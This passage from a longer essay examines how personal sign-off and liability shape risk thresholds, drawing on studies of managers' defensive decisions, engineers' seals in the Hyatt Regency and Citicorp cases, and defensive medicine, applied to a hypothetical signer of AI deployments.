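which is lowest when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Now suppose her employer counts the error ten times as heavily whenever the event happens. Her best report becomes

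p = 10q / (10q + 1 − q).

If Okafor thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster, she should report 53%. Lopsided blame distorts her stated probability much as it moves the cut-off in the signal detection model. The direction of the distortion can also change. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe agencies that take the blame for both false positives and false negatives, which they call "accountability ping-pong". They recommend measures of accuracy that separate judgments of probability from judgments of value. Okafor would then record her estimate of the chance of an accident separately from the level of risk she is willing to accept.

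### How often managers protect themselves

Few experiments give people a reason to fear for their jobs, but researchers can survey managers about what they did when they had such a reason. For *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision was and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

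The researchers consider these figures conservative, because managers are likely to under-report and those with the most to hide may not have passed the survey on to their subordinates. However, the survey's wording tends to raise the figures, because a decision can have a defensive component and still be the one the manager thinks best for the organisation.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams tried to learn from mistakes rather than find a culprit. The correlation was −0.31, so this attitude accounts for about a tenth of the variation between managers. The correlation with speaking up to superiors was weaker, at −0.15. The article's text also reports that experienced managers make fewer defensive decisions and older ones make more, but its regression table shows the reverse, so it is best to disregard both findings.

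Of the actual cases the managers described, 35% involved avoiding a conflict and 19% involved giving in to pressure from above. One manager kept a senior colleague in post despite being fairly sure that this would damage the service, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, although an outsider looked better. Unlike doctors, the managers worried little about legal consequences. If AI companies are similar, Okafor's relations with the people she works with could affect her limit more than any law does, though this might not hold for someone who could go to prison for what they signed.

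The survey can't establish causation, since managers who make defensive decisions may also be quicker to describe their teams as unforgiving. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) tested causation in *Coping with uncertainty* by giving 315 managers imaginary scenarios. Defensive choices increased when a team lacked psychological safety (people could not safely admit mistakes) and its leader also lacked authenticity. Either quality was enough to offset the lack of the other. The researchers put the cost of defensive decisions at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate. People may also choose more bravely in a scenario than they would at work.

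### Whether the signature itself matters

Signing could also affect people directly, by reminding them of their duty to be honest. For several years, a famous 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman seemed to show that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom.

The first experiment paid 101 students for each puzzle they said they had solved. Among those who signed at the bottom of the claim form, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A second, smaller experiment had a similar result. The third used forms from 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had a reason to understate their mileage. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom. Governments in several countries tried having people sign at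 the top.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies, none of which reproduced the effect. All five original authors joined the project for the last study, a direct repeat of the first experiment with 1,235 people, which was large enough to detect quite a small effect. The team also noticed that, oddly, the two groups of customers in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles on their previous odometer readings, before the experiment began.

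After the team posted the data, other researchers found evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance figures. They published it in 2021 on Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research. Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had apparently written down their new mileage without rounding it. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and looked like copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. The researchers could not tell from the data who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper that year. In 2023, the blog reported in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone had also tampered with the first experiment by moving rows of data between groups.

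The failed replications mostly compare two places to sign, so they provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues draw no conclusion about this. In their dice-rolling study, people who signed first reported an average total of 14.8, and those who didn't sign first reported 14.5. Honest reports would have averaged 13.

A more explicit promise may have a larger effect. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* describes an online tax game in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States took one of 21 oaths or none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 had no significant effect, so the wording mattered.

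All of these studies test whether people will report something they already know, such as their mileage or income. An oath might therefore discourage Okafor from hiding a bad test result, but it is much less likely to help her notice that the tests left out the agent's riskiest work.

The 1989 experiment on political opinions also used signatures. The researchers asked accountable participants to sign their names in order to strengthen their sense of personal accountability. But everyone who signed also expected to defend their views to somebody, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the signature from the effect of that expectation.

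### When several people check the same thing

Nina Mazar, one of the retracted paper's five authors, told The Harvard Crimson (*HBS Professors’ Research Submitted for Retraction Following Allegations of Fraudulent Data*) that all five had the data file before they submitted the paper, and that "all five of us should have done a better job of scrutinizing it." Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less when they believe others share the duty to act.

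In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané showed that people were less likely to help when they thought others were also aware of the emergency. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

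In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already checked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent plenty of time on the task and looked over almost all of each board, so the second group seems to have looked without paying full attention. A company that checked only whether its reviewers had opened every file would not have noticed the difference.

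A second checker is still useful. Someone who finds 4.2 defects in five misses 16% of them. Two such people, working independently, would both miss only 2.6%. If each relied on the other and found defects only at the lower rate, they would both miss about 12%. That is still better than one attentive person, but more than four times the rate the company might expect. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If both of the insurer's reviewers read the same summary by the same test engineer, both could miss an error in it, however attentive they were.

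### Rare and severe harms

As Chang and colleagues point out, almost all the earlier experiments took place in a single session and gave people little chance to learn. They also used tasks for which the experimenters knew the right answer. The tournament avoided these problems, but about three times a month its forecasters learned how a question had turned out, whereas someone who signs off AI systems may wait years to learn how a decision turned out.

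A signer who reviews four systems a year, one in ten of them dangerous, would see about four dangerous systems in a decade. In the earlier example of choosing a cut-off, the signer whose limit was best for society missed 1.6% of dangerous systems, and the one who worried too much about delay missed 16%. Their chances of getting through the decade without a miss are 94% and 50%, respectively. Judging signers by results would therefore reward the signer with the loose limit half the time, and neither would get enough feedback to improve. Accuracy in predicting smaller, more frequent incidents could be a substitute, but only if predicting them takes the same skills as preventing a catastrophe.

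Experimenters have also tried only a few of the possible accountability arrangements. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes six ways an intelligence analyst's audience might vary. The audience might be of equal or higher rank, have known or unknown views, be collaborative or adversarial, care about method or results, tolerate dissent or not, and react mildly or harshly to failure. Those choices alone allow 64 combinations.

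The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to AI companies than their size. Conformity, for example, could well be stronger at work, because a manager usually knows her superiors' wishes better than a student in an experiment knows a stranger's politics, and has more to lose by ignoring them. Experimenters cannot threaten participants with ruin or prison, so evidence about how people set limits under such threats has to come from professions whose members already face them when they sign.

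## Engineers' seals: signing that a design meets a set standard

Licensed engineers in the United States can lose their livelihood over what they sign. Wyoming passed the first state licensing law in 1907, and by 1950 all 48 states had one, according to Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022). To become a professional engineer, a person needs an accredited degree and four years of increasingly responsible experience, and must pass two exams. The engineer then uses a personal seal, usually a stamp, on drawings and other documents.

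### What an engineer asserts by sealing

An engineer who seals a drawing asserts that it meets the profession's standards and that he or she knows the work well enough to judge. Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes an engineer who took over a half-built church after its designers left over a fee dispute. The county wanted sealed plans before it would issue a new permit. He replaced the designers' seal with his own and added a note that he took no responsibility for the plans and was signing only to affirm that he would oversee construction. The state licensing board accused him of misusing his seal, and he settled for a $1,500 fine and kept his licence. Engineers call what he did plan stamping, which means sealing work that one did not direct.

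The legal term for the involvement a signer needs is "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once defined it as "direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work". Its 2019 definition adds that reviewing drawings after others have prepared them is not enough. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* sets a practical test. The signer must be able to answer questions from a competent engineer in the same field, such as those about the choice of materials or the method of analysis, in enough detail to show that they made or reviewed the decisions and understood them. This test resembles the accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found most useful, in which an informed audience asks how someone reached a judgment.

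NSPE's ethics board has found it hard to define how involved an engineer must be in a design before sealing it. In Case 86-02, a firm's chief engineer sealed plans by engineers working under his general direction, some of them unlicensed. He had too many projects to review every design in detail, but he trusted the people he had hired. The board ruled that it was unethical for him to seal plans he had neither prepared nor reviewed in detail. Many engineers objected because the ruling made a common practice a breach of the society's code. In Case 90-06, the board softened its position and allowed an engineer to seal other people's plans after directing the work and reviewing it "in some detail".

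The board explained that its code should not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard". The original ruling may well have been unworkable for a busy firm. But the board had tested the rule against the habits of the people it would have exposed, and then loosened it.

NSPE still limits what an engineer may seal. In a more recent case, a public agency chose the repair method for each stretch of an underground pipe network, did not give its contractor the data on the pipes' condition, and then asked the contractor's engineer to seal the drawings. NSPE concluded that he should refuse because he had only drafted somebody else's design. Some states are stricter. Hoke reports that in Florida an engineer who takes over a project must be able to produce evidence of having reworked the entire design process.

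### What a board and a court can do

A state board can suspend or revoke an engineer's licence. Missouri's grounds include incompetence, misconduct, gross negligence and dishonesty. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals accepted a definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". Inadvertence alone does not qualify, so an engineer who checks carefully but still makes a mistake has some protection. That should encourage checking because, in Calfee and Craswell's terms, extra care reliably lowers the chance of blame.

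Civil courts infer less from a seal. In *Beware the Stamp?*, the construction lawyer Peloquin (2015) describes searching higher-court decisions in other states and finding no support for an opponent's argument that an engineer was liable for a defect simply because "he stamped the plans". In a 2005 case, a federal appeals court held that an architect's seal on plans that included another designer's floor did not by itself create liability for negligence. An engineer can still owe damages for careless work or breach of contract. The question may not be settled everywhere, because some plaintiffs in Missouri cite the *Duncan* case to argue that a seal alone creates a duty, according to vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability*. Still, Peloquin's evidence suggests that sealing plans mainly puts an engineer's licence at risk and adds little to the damages they might owe.

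### Who writes the limit

An engineer who seals a design is mostly applying safety limits that others have set. Committees write loads and safety factors into codes, and the engineer certifies that the design complies.

The American standard for loads on buildings includes the following combination, which Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, use:

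1.2D + 1.0L + 1.0W,

where D is the weight of the building, L the load from its use and W the load from wind. The engineer works out the force that this combination puts on each part of the structure and divides it by the part's strength. If the result reaches 1, the part is at its limit. Suppose a column has to carry 100 tonnes of the building's own weight, 50 tonnes of people and furniture, and 40 tonnes from wind. The demand is 120 + 50 + 40 = 210 tonnes. A column with a strength of 200 tonnes fails. One with a strength of 262 tonnes passes with a ratio of 0.8.

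The engineer estimates the 100-tonne load and picks the column, but a committee chose the factor of 1.2. An engineer who used 1.0 instead would break the code, and any competent colleague could find the mistake by repeating the calculation. Okafor, by contrast, could protect herself by writing a limit of 10 incidents instead of 5.

A code sets only a minimum, however, so engineers can be stricter. MEICON (2022), a project on wasted energy in construction, surveyed structural engineers and found that many often add more capacity than a design requires, even though they trust their codes. According to the Building Centre, respondents said uncertainty about the design was a key reason for using only 80% of a part's capacity, which makes the part 25% stronger than the code requires. *Minimising energy in construction*, which reports a survey of 129 practitioners, puts typical waste of structural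 material in real buildings at around 50%.

Fear of blame could explain some of this, since a collapse would ruin the engineer, while the client pays for unneeded steel and seldom notices. A more ordinary explanation is that using one size of beam throughout a building saves labour, though it wastes steel. *Minimising energy in construction* suggests that engineers may also hold mistaken beliefs or repeat old methods without asking whether they suit the job. It is fairly clear that engineers tend to use their discretion to add material, but unclear how much of it they add to protect themselves.

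Engineers also have discretion in applying a code. They decide which loads to examine, how to classify a part of the structure, and who will design the joints. These choices can loosen a limit without changing its numbers, and they mattered in the two best-known cases.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the roof, through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor walkway directly below it. Nuts on the rods supported the beams, so the joints on the upper walkway had to hold up only that walkway.

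The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and the other from those beams to the walkway below. If each walkway put a load *w* on a joint, the rods at the roof carried 2*w* in either design. But in the new design, the joint between rod and beam on the upper walkway carried 2*w* instead of *w*, because the lower walkway hung from it.

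The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) concluded that the joints as built had only 31% of the strength expected under the city's code. With the original rods, the figure would have been about 60%. Changing the rods doubled the load on the same joint, which roughly halved the figure. The original design also broke the code, but the Bureau found that it would have held the load on the walkways that evening. The code's safety margin was large enough to make up for the weak joint until the load on it doubled.

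Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, ran the project. Duncan testified that he expected Havens to design the joints, but his drawings looked like a finished design, and Havens took them for one. When a technician at the engineering firm asked about the new rods, Duncan replied that they were "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also assured the architect, without having done the necessary calculations, that the change was sound. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but evidently none of them had checked the design properly, as the experiments on shared inspection would suggest.

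The engineers had one more chance to find the mistake after the atrium roof collapsed during construction, when the owner paid them an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium. They reported that they had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof steel.

The state board revoked both engineers' certificates and the firm's, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld this in 1988, although it struck out one finding of misconduct against Gillum. He had argued that he could not be held responsible for the fabricator's drawings because he had no authority over the people who made them. But the statute made an engineer who sealed any plan responsible for the whole project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, and Gillum had disclaimed none. The court also ruled that industry custom was no defence. The statute was harsh on an engineer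 who did not control the fabricator, but Gillum's firm could reject the drawings, and its own procedures called for a detailed check of such joints.

According to the court, the engineers "were subject to discipline whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". The law thus held them accountable for their process, but the board did not file its complaint until February 1984, two and a half years after the collapse. An engineer who does not expect a building to fall may not expect anyone to examine the calculations. The code's limit was strict enough at the Hyatt, but the engineer who sealed the drawings had not made sure that anyone checked the joints against it.

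### The Citicorp tower

The 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan stands on four columns, one at the middle of each side. Its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, became the profession's standard example of an honest signer after Morgenstern (1995) told his story in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*.

In June 1978, a year after the building's completion, a student's call about the columns led LeMessurier to recalculate the effect of wind. The city's code required a calculation only for wind blowing straight at a face of the building. He now tried wind from a corner and found that it raised the strain in some diagonal braces by 40%. He had also recently learned that the steel contractor had bolted the braces instead of welding them, and that LeMessurier's own New York office had approved the change.

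A joint in a brace has to resist the pull of the wind minus the weight of the building pressing down on it. The weight stays the same however hard the wind blows. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight offsets 75, so the bolts carry 25. If the wind force rises to 140, the bolts carry 65, an increase of 160%, which is the figure Morgenstern gives for the tower. The standard formulas include a safety factor for this reason, but LeMessurier's team left it out because they had classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt, rather than as columns.

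LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would come about once every 16 years. A 410-ton sliding concrete block near the top reduced swaying and would lengthen this to 55 years, but it needed electricity, which a storm could cut off. He expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace, and he considered keeping silent, but he told his insurers, the architect, the bank and the city. Welders worked at night from August to October, fixing steel plates over more than 200 joints. His insurer paid $2 million towards the repairs, and the bank did not sue. According to MIT's *The Right Stuff*, the insurer then lowered his premiums.

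These consequences were unusually mild. Arthur Nusbaum, the project manager for the repairs, gave Morgenstern a reason for leniency: "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?" Leslie Robertson, the engineer who advised on the crisis, admired LeMessurier but doubted that every engineer would do the same. LeMessurier was a famous designer with insurance and a cooperative client, so his case alone is weak evidence of how signers usually behave.

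Colleagues have also disputed parts of his account. Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* (2002), quotes a former managing principal at the firm who said LeMessurier had studied corner winds at the outset and decided they did not govern the design. He also said he had discussed the change to bolts with LeMessurier. Kremer also objects to what the bank told the public. It announced that there was "no danger" while officials secretly planned to evacuate the neighbourhood if a storm approached, and LeMessurier supplied the material for the cover story. NSPE's ethics board later considered a very similar scenario and decided that avoiding panic did not justify keeping thousands of people ignorant of a risk to their lives. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* reviews a recent book by Michael Greenburg that gives a less flattering picture of LeMessurier's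 motives. The review puts as much blame on a fragmented design process, in which nobody made sure he heard about the bolts.

The tower may not have been in danger at all. Park and colleagues, who work at the US standards institute, modelled a similar building with modern methods. Corner winds used 53% to 61% of the capacity of the braces they examined, while winds on a face used 72% to 82%. The model left out neighbouring buildings and the tower's sloping top. Duthinh reports in a later article, *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, that the original wind-tunnel tests, which did include the neighbours, also found that face winds pushed harder on the building as a whole. He thinks LeMessurier treated a corner wind as two full face winds that peak at the same moment, but the peaks don't coincide. In DeCarolis's *Citicorp Building*, an architect who says he was the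 student who made the call recalls that he was in his first year and knew nothing about corner winds.

If Duthinh is right, LeMessurier's celebrated disclosure was at least partly a false alarm that cost between $4 million and $8 million. But corner winds were not the only reason for the repairs, and the decision could still have been a good one. Even if LeMessurier had given his calculation only a 1% chance of being correct, a collapse rate of one in 16 years would have meant a yearly risk of about one in 1,600 that a skyscraper would fall on Manhattan.

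### Does licensing make engineering safer?

Many American engineers never need a seal. From about 1940, manufacturers and utilities persuaded states to exempt their staff from licensing, arguing that the company would answer for any harm. In Machine Design, the engineer Stuart Walesh writes that every state except Arkansas and Oklahoma has such an exemption. He blames the exemptions for a culture that puts profit first, and lists disasters at exempt organisations, including the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. After a series of gas fires in Massachusetts, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that states remove the exemption that applied in that case.

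The list can't show that licensing would have prevented these disasters. Exempt companies make most of the country's cars and aircraft, so their products would be involved in most car and aircraft accidents under any rule. The Hyatt had licensed engineers in charge, although Missouri's exemption appeared to cover the fabricator's engineers. The court responded by holding the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the fabricator's work. Walesh concedes that a study showing that exemptions cause deaths "has yet to happen", and relies on professional judgment instead. Comparing gas accidents in states that drop the exemption with those in states that keep it would be a start, although serious accidents may be too rare to reveal a difference.

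Professional societies benefit from licensing because it reserves work for their members. NSPE objected to the sealing of the underground pipe drawings partly because it "devalues the work of engineering professionals". The society may still be right about safety, but its support for licensing is weak evidence that licensing works. There is better support for the narrower claim that a board can use a seal to identify whose licence to examine, and a written code to check the work against.

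### Software engineers and a proposed AI profession

Licensing has not spread widely among software engineers. Hadley (2022) recounts in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* that Texas became the first state to license them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national exam began in 2013, but the organisers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Few programmers had a reason to take it, because their employers did not require a licence. Hadley attributes the failure to a lack of interest outside Texas, generous exemptions within the state, and weak enforcement.

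Software also lacked an equivalent of the building code. A structural engineer can compare a joint with a required strength, but software engineers had no comparable figure for judging whether a program was safe enough. Without one, an engineer who sealed a program would have been vouching for their own judgment more than certifying that the program met a standard.

In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) nevertheless propose a new profession for AI. The law would require an "AI Architect" to sign off certain systems during development and again at deployment. The architect would also approve the explanations a company gives of its system's decisions. They warn that companies can alter such explanations, for example to protect trade secrets or attract customers, and that a bank employee could use a false one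 to cover up an improper loan refusal.

An AI Architect's professional duties would override their employer's instructions, and the employer could not lawfully dismiss them for carrying out those duties. This would address a weakness of ordinary sign-off, where someone who refuses to sign may lose their job. A regulator could strike a negligent architect off the register, and insurance would compensate victims. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions already require such insurance.

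The proposal follows engineering more closely in making the signer personally accountable than in giving the signer a code to check designs against. AI Architects would be expected to follow best practice and justify their decisions to other experts. But Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers' safety frameworks usually lack explicit quantitative limits on risk. Until somebody writes those limits, an AI Architect would often have to choose the limit as well as certify that a system meets it, and would have the same reasons as Okafor to choose one that protects the signer.

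## Clinical sign-off: deciding case by case under personal liability

An engineer can check a drawing against a code before sealing it, but doctors' guidelines seldom settle a particular case, and doctors sign many times a day. A radiologist signs a report that a scan looks normal, and an emergency doctor signs an order to admit one patient and a form to send another home. Each signature ties a patient's case to a named doctor, who has applied a threshold for how much suspicion justifies another test, admission or surgery. That threshold may not be written down. A doctor who orders tests on weaker suspicion has a stricter threshold.

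Medicine also provides the best evidence on how liability changes such thresholds, because American states have reformed their malpractice laws at different times and one large group of American patients cannot sue at all.

### How malpractice law judges a decision

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things a patient must prove to hold a doctor liable: the doctor had a duty to treat them, the doctor fell short of professional standards, this failure caused an injury, and the injury led to a loss that a court can compensate. The doctor's signature on a chart helps mainly to prove the duty, because it shows whose patient this was, so signing doesn't make the doctor liable for everything that follows.

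Patients who sue must prove an injury, so a missed diagnosis is much riskier for the doctor than a false alarm. If a doctor sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, the harm is severe and easy to trace. If the doctor keeps a healthy patient overnight for tests, the patient loses a day, an insurer pays most of the bill, and the patient usually has no injury to sue over.

Hindsight adds to the risk. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that an abnormality on an X-ray can become so obvious once somebody points it out that jurors see it too. They then find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. Unlike the radiologist, the jurors look at the X-ray knowing that there is something to find.

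Courts don't reliably separate careful doctors from careless ones. Kessler's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* reports that only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence receives compensation, and that five-sixths of compensated cases show no evidence of negligence. In Calfee and Craswell's model, such errors weaken the reason to take care, unless extra care still lowers the chance of a claim. Extra care may have that effect in medicine. According to Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?*, doctors who spent more faced fewer claims in six of seven specialties. In internal medicine, the chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year was 1.5% for the lowest spenders, at about $19,000 per admission, and 0.3% for the highest, at about $39,000. The study adjusted for differences between patients but could not show that the spending prevented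 the claims, though a doctor who believes it did still has a reason to order more.

Few doctors pay damages from their own pockets. Most carry malpractice insurance, and Kessler notes that their premiums depend only weakly on their record of claims. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite data showing that 31% of American doctors have been sued at some point, and that more than 70% of claims end without a payment. But insurance doesn't cover stress, lost time or damage to a doctor's reputation.

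### What doctors say

Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide or withhold mainly to protect themselves. They may order tests the patient doesn't need, or avoid patients and procedures that might lead to a lawsuit.

In the best-known survey, Studdert and colleagues questioned 824 Pennsylvania doctors in 2003 from six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, such as neurosurgery and obstetrics. Fox News reported that 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals. Some also avoided patients with complex problems, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005). The timing probably raised these figures, because several large insurers had just left the state and premiums had risen sharply.

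Recent surveys elsewhere found similar results. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* (2026) found that 95% of 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, reported at least one defensive practice during their careers and 80% reported avoiding high-risk patients. In a survey of emergency doctors in Turkey, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (2026), 77% had reconsidered at least one decision because of a possible lawsuit. The figure was 83% among those who knew of a colleague who had been sued and 54% among the rest.

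These surveys measure how many doctors report practicing defensive medicine but not how often they do it, so someone who orders one needless scan a year can give the same answer as someone who orders one every day. The clinical review *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that 2.9% of the cost of hospital inpatient care is purely defensive and another 10.1% partly so. Estimates of the national cost range from $46 billion to $300 billion a year, but most fall between $50 billion and $65 billion, less than 3% of American health spending. Even some of these lower estimates may be too high. The review attributes about $55 billion in 2008 to defensive medicine, but *Does Defensive Medicine Change the Behaviors of Vascular Surgeons?* describes what appears to be the same estimate as covering the whole liability system.

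### Heart patients in states that limited liability

Researchers can study defensive medicine by asking doctors why they ordered a test, or by checking whether doctors order fewer tests when the law changes. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used the second approach, with records of nearly all elderly Americans hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. It compared how spending and health changed in states that directly limited malpractice liability during this period, for example by capping damages, and in states that did not.

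Hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% in states that had directly limited liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Kessler calculates that the extra treatment caused by liability pressure had cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. Spending fell more for patients with milder heart disease than for those who had had heart attacks. A shift in the threshold for treatment should produce this pattern, because it changes the decision only for borderline patients.

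In later work, Kessler and McClellan found that liability pressure affected diagnosis more than treatment. They also estimated that reducing the legal defence burden by a quarter would cut treatment intensity by about 6%, and that settling claims six months sooner would cut hospital costs by 2.8%. If these estimates are right, doctors fear the process of being sued as well as the verdict.

Other researchers have challenged the main result. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a reanalysis of the 1980s reforms. It found a similar fall in spending with control variables like Kessler and McClellan's, but the fall nearly disappeared when more controls were added. In nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005, the brief reports no significant change in hospital spending on elderly patients and a 4% to 5% rise in spending directed by physicians.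 One possible reason is that doctors who feel safer from lawsuits take on riskier patients and procedures, which cost more.

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reform, in work funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in limiting liability. They conclude that caps on compensation for pain and suffering generally reduce the use of health care without making patients worse off. They exclude diagnostic tests and childbirth, where the results conflict. This is a problem for the theory of defensive medicine, since needless tests are its most familiar example. But the conflict may also arise because caps are a weak test of the theory, as they reduce what an insurer might have to pay without sparing the doctor the lawsuit.

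### Patients who cannot sue

A stronger test would remove the possibility of a lawsuit altogether, and the US military health system comes close to this. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Their families can, and so can active-duty personnel treated at civilian hospitals.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between military and civilian hospitals. Their comparison amounts to

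effect of immunity = (A<sub>on</sub> − A<sub>off</sub>) − (F<sub>on</sub> − F<sub>off</sub>),

where A is average spending on active-duty patients, F is average spending on family members and other patients who can always sue, and the labels show whether treatment took place on or off a base. Suppose care costs $10,000 per patient off base for both groups. On base, it costs $9,000 for active-duty patients and $9,500 for families. The families' figures suggest that military hospitals are $500 cheaper for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. The other $500 of the active-duty difference, or 5%, would be the effect of immunity.

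These figures are invented, but the real estimate was also about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. The researchers found a similar result when base hospitals closed and many active-duty patients moved to civilian care, where they could sue. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, and their death and readmission rates showed no sign of worse care.

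Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Active-duty patients are healthier than most, and military doctors may gain less from ordering tests because they are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary. The study also measures something slightly different from personal liability, because the federal government, not the doctor, pays any damages when a family member sues over care on a base. Doctors may therefore have changed their practice because a claim would lead others to examine their work, rather than because it could bankrupt them. The immunity is also less complete today, since a 2019 law lets troops claim compensation from a review board, though they still cannot sue, as Task & Purpose, a military news site, explains.

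The 5% effect is compatible with surveys in which more than 90% of doctors admit to defensive medicine, because nearly all doctors could practise it occasionally without adding much to the total cost of care. The surveys are better evidence of how widespread the fear of liability is, while the military study gives a better estimate of how much that fear changes care.

### When both choices carry a risk

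Frakes and Gruber also studied 1,016,606 births in military families. MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"* reports that doctors who were immune from lawsuits performed about 4% more caesarean sections. Gruber explains that defensive medicine can mean less treatment when doctors worry about harm caused by their own actions. He adds that this could be useful, since doctors in effect earn more from caesareans, which gives them a financial reason to perform too many.

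Other studies suggest the opposite. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesareans, cites an American study in which 17.2% of clinicians who had been sued recommended a caesarean, compared with 11.3% of those who had not. Of the findings Courtemanche and Garuccio collected on malpractice reform and childbirth procedures, 10 show reductions, 10 show increases and 30 show no clear effect.

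The conflict makes sense if obstetricians can be blamed either for harming the baby by waiting too long or for injuring the mother by operating. Fear of blame would then lead to more surgery or less, depending on which accusation seems more likely in a particular hospital or case.

The clearest improvement in childbirth came from a different reform, limits on joint and several liability. Under that rule, a patient injured by several defendants can collect the full award from any one of them. Some states have limited it so that defendants who were less at fault do not have to pay the others' shares. In the review by Courtemanche and Garuccio, six results link these limits to better outcomes for mothers or babies, three show no effect, and none shows harm. The results come from only a handful of studies, but they suggest that doctors may take more care when what they could have to pay depends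 on their own conduct and not a colleague's.

### Recalls after mammograms

Breast cancer screening is the clearest example of a threshold. A radiologist examines X-rays of a woman with no symptoms and either clears her or recalls her for more tests.

American radiologists have good reason to fear missing a breast cancer, but they overestimate their risk of being sued. Joann Elmore, who has studied the subject for years, told DOTmed that failure to detect breast cancer had been the leading cause of malpractice suits. According to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*, radiologists in 2002 put their chance of being sued in the next five years at 41%, although only 8% had faced a claim in the previous five. In 2006, the figures were 35% and 10%.

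Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared 5.5 million American and British screening mammograms of women aged 50 and over from 1996 to 1999. American radiologists recalled 14.4% of women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, while British radiologists recalled 7.6%, as Tanner reported for CBS News. American women also had two to three times as many open surgical biopsies, according to UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003). Yet the two countries detected cancer at about the same rate.

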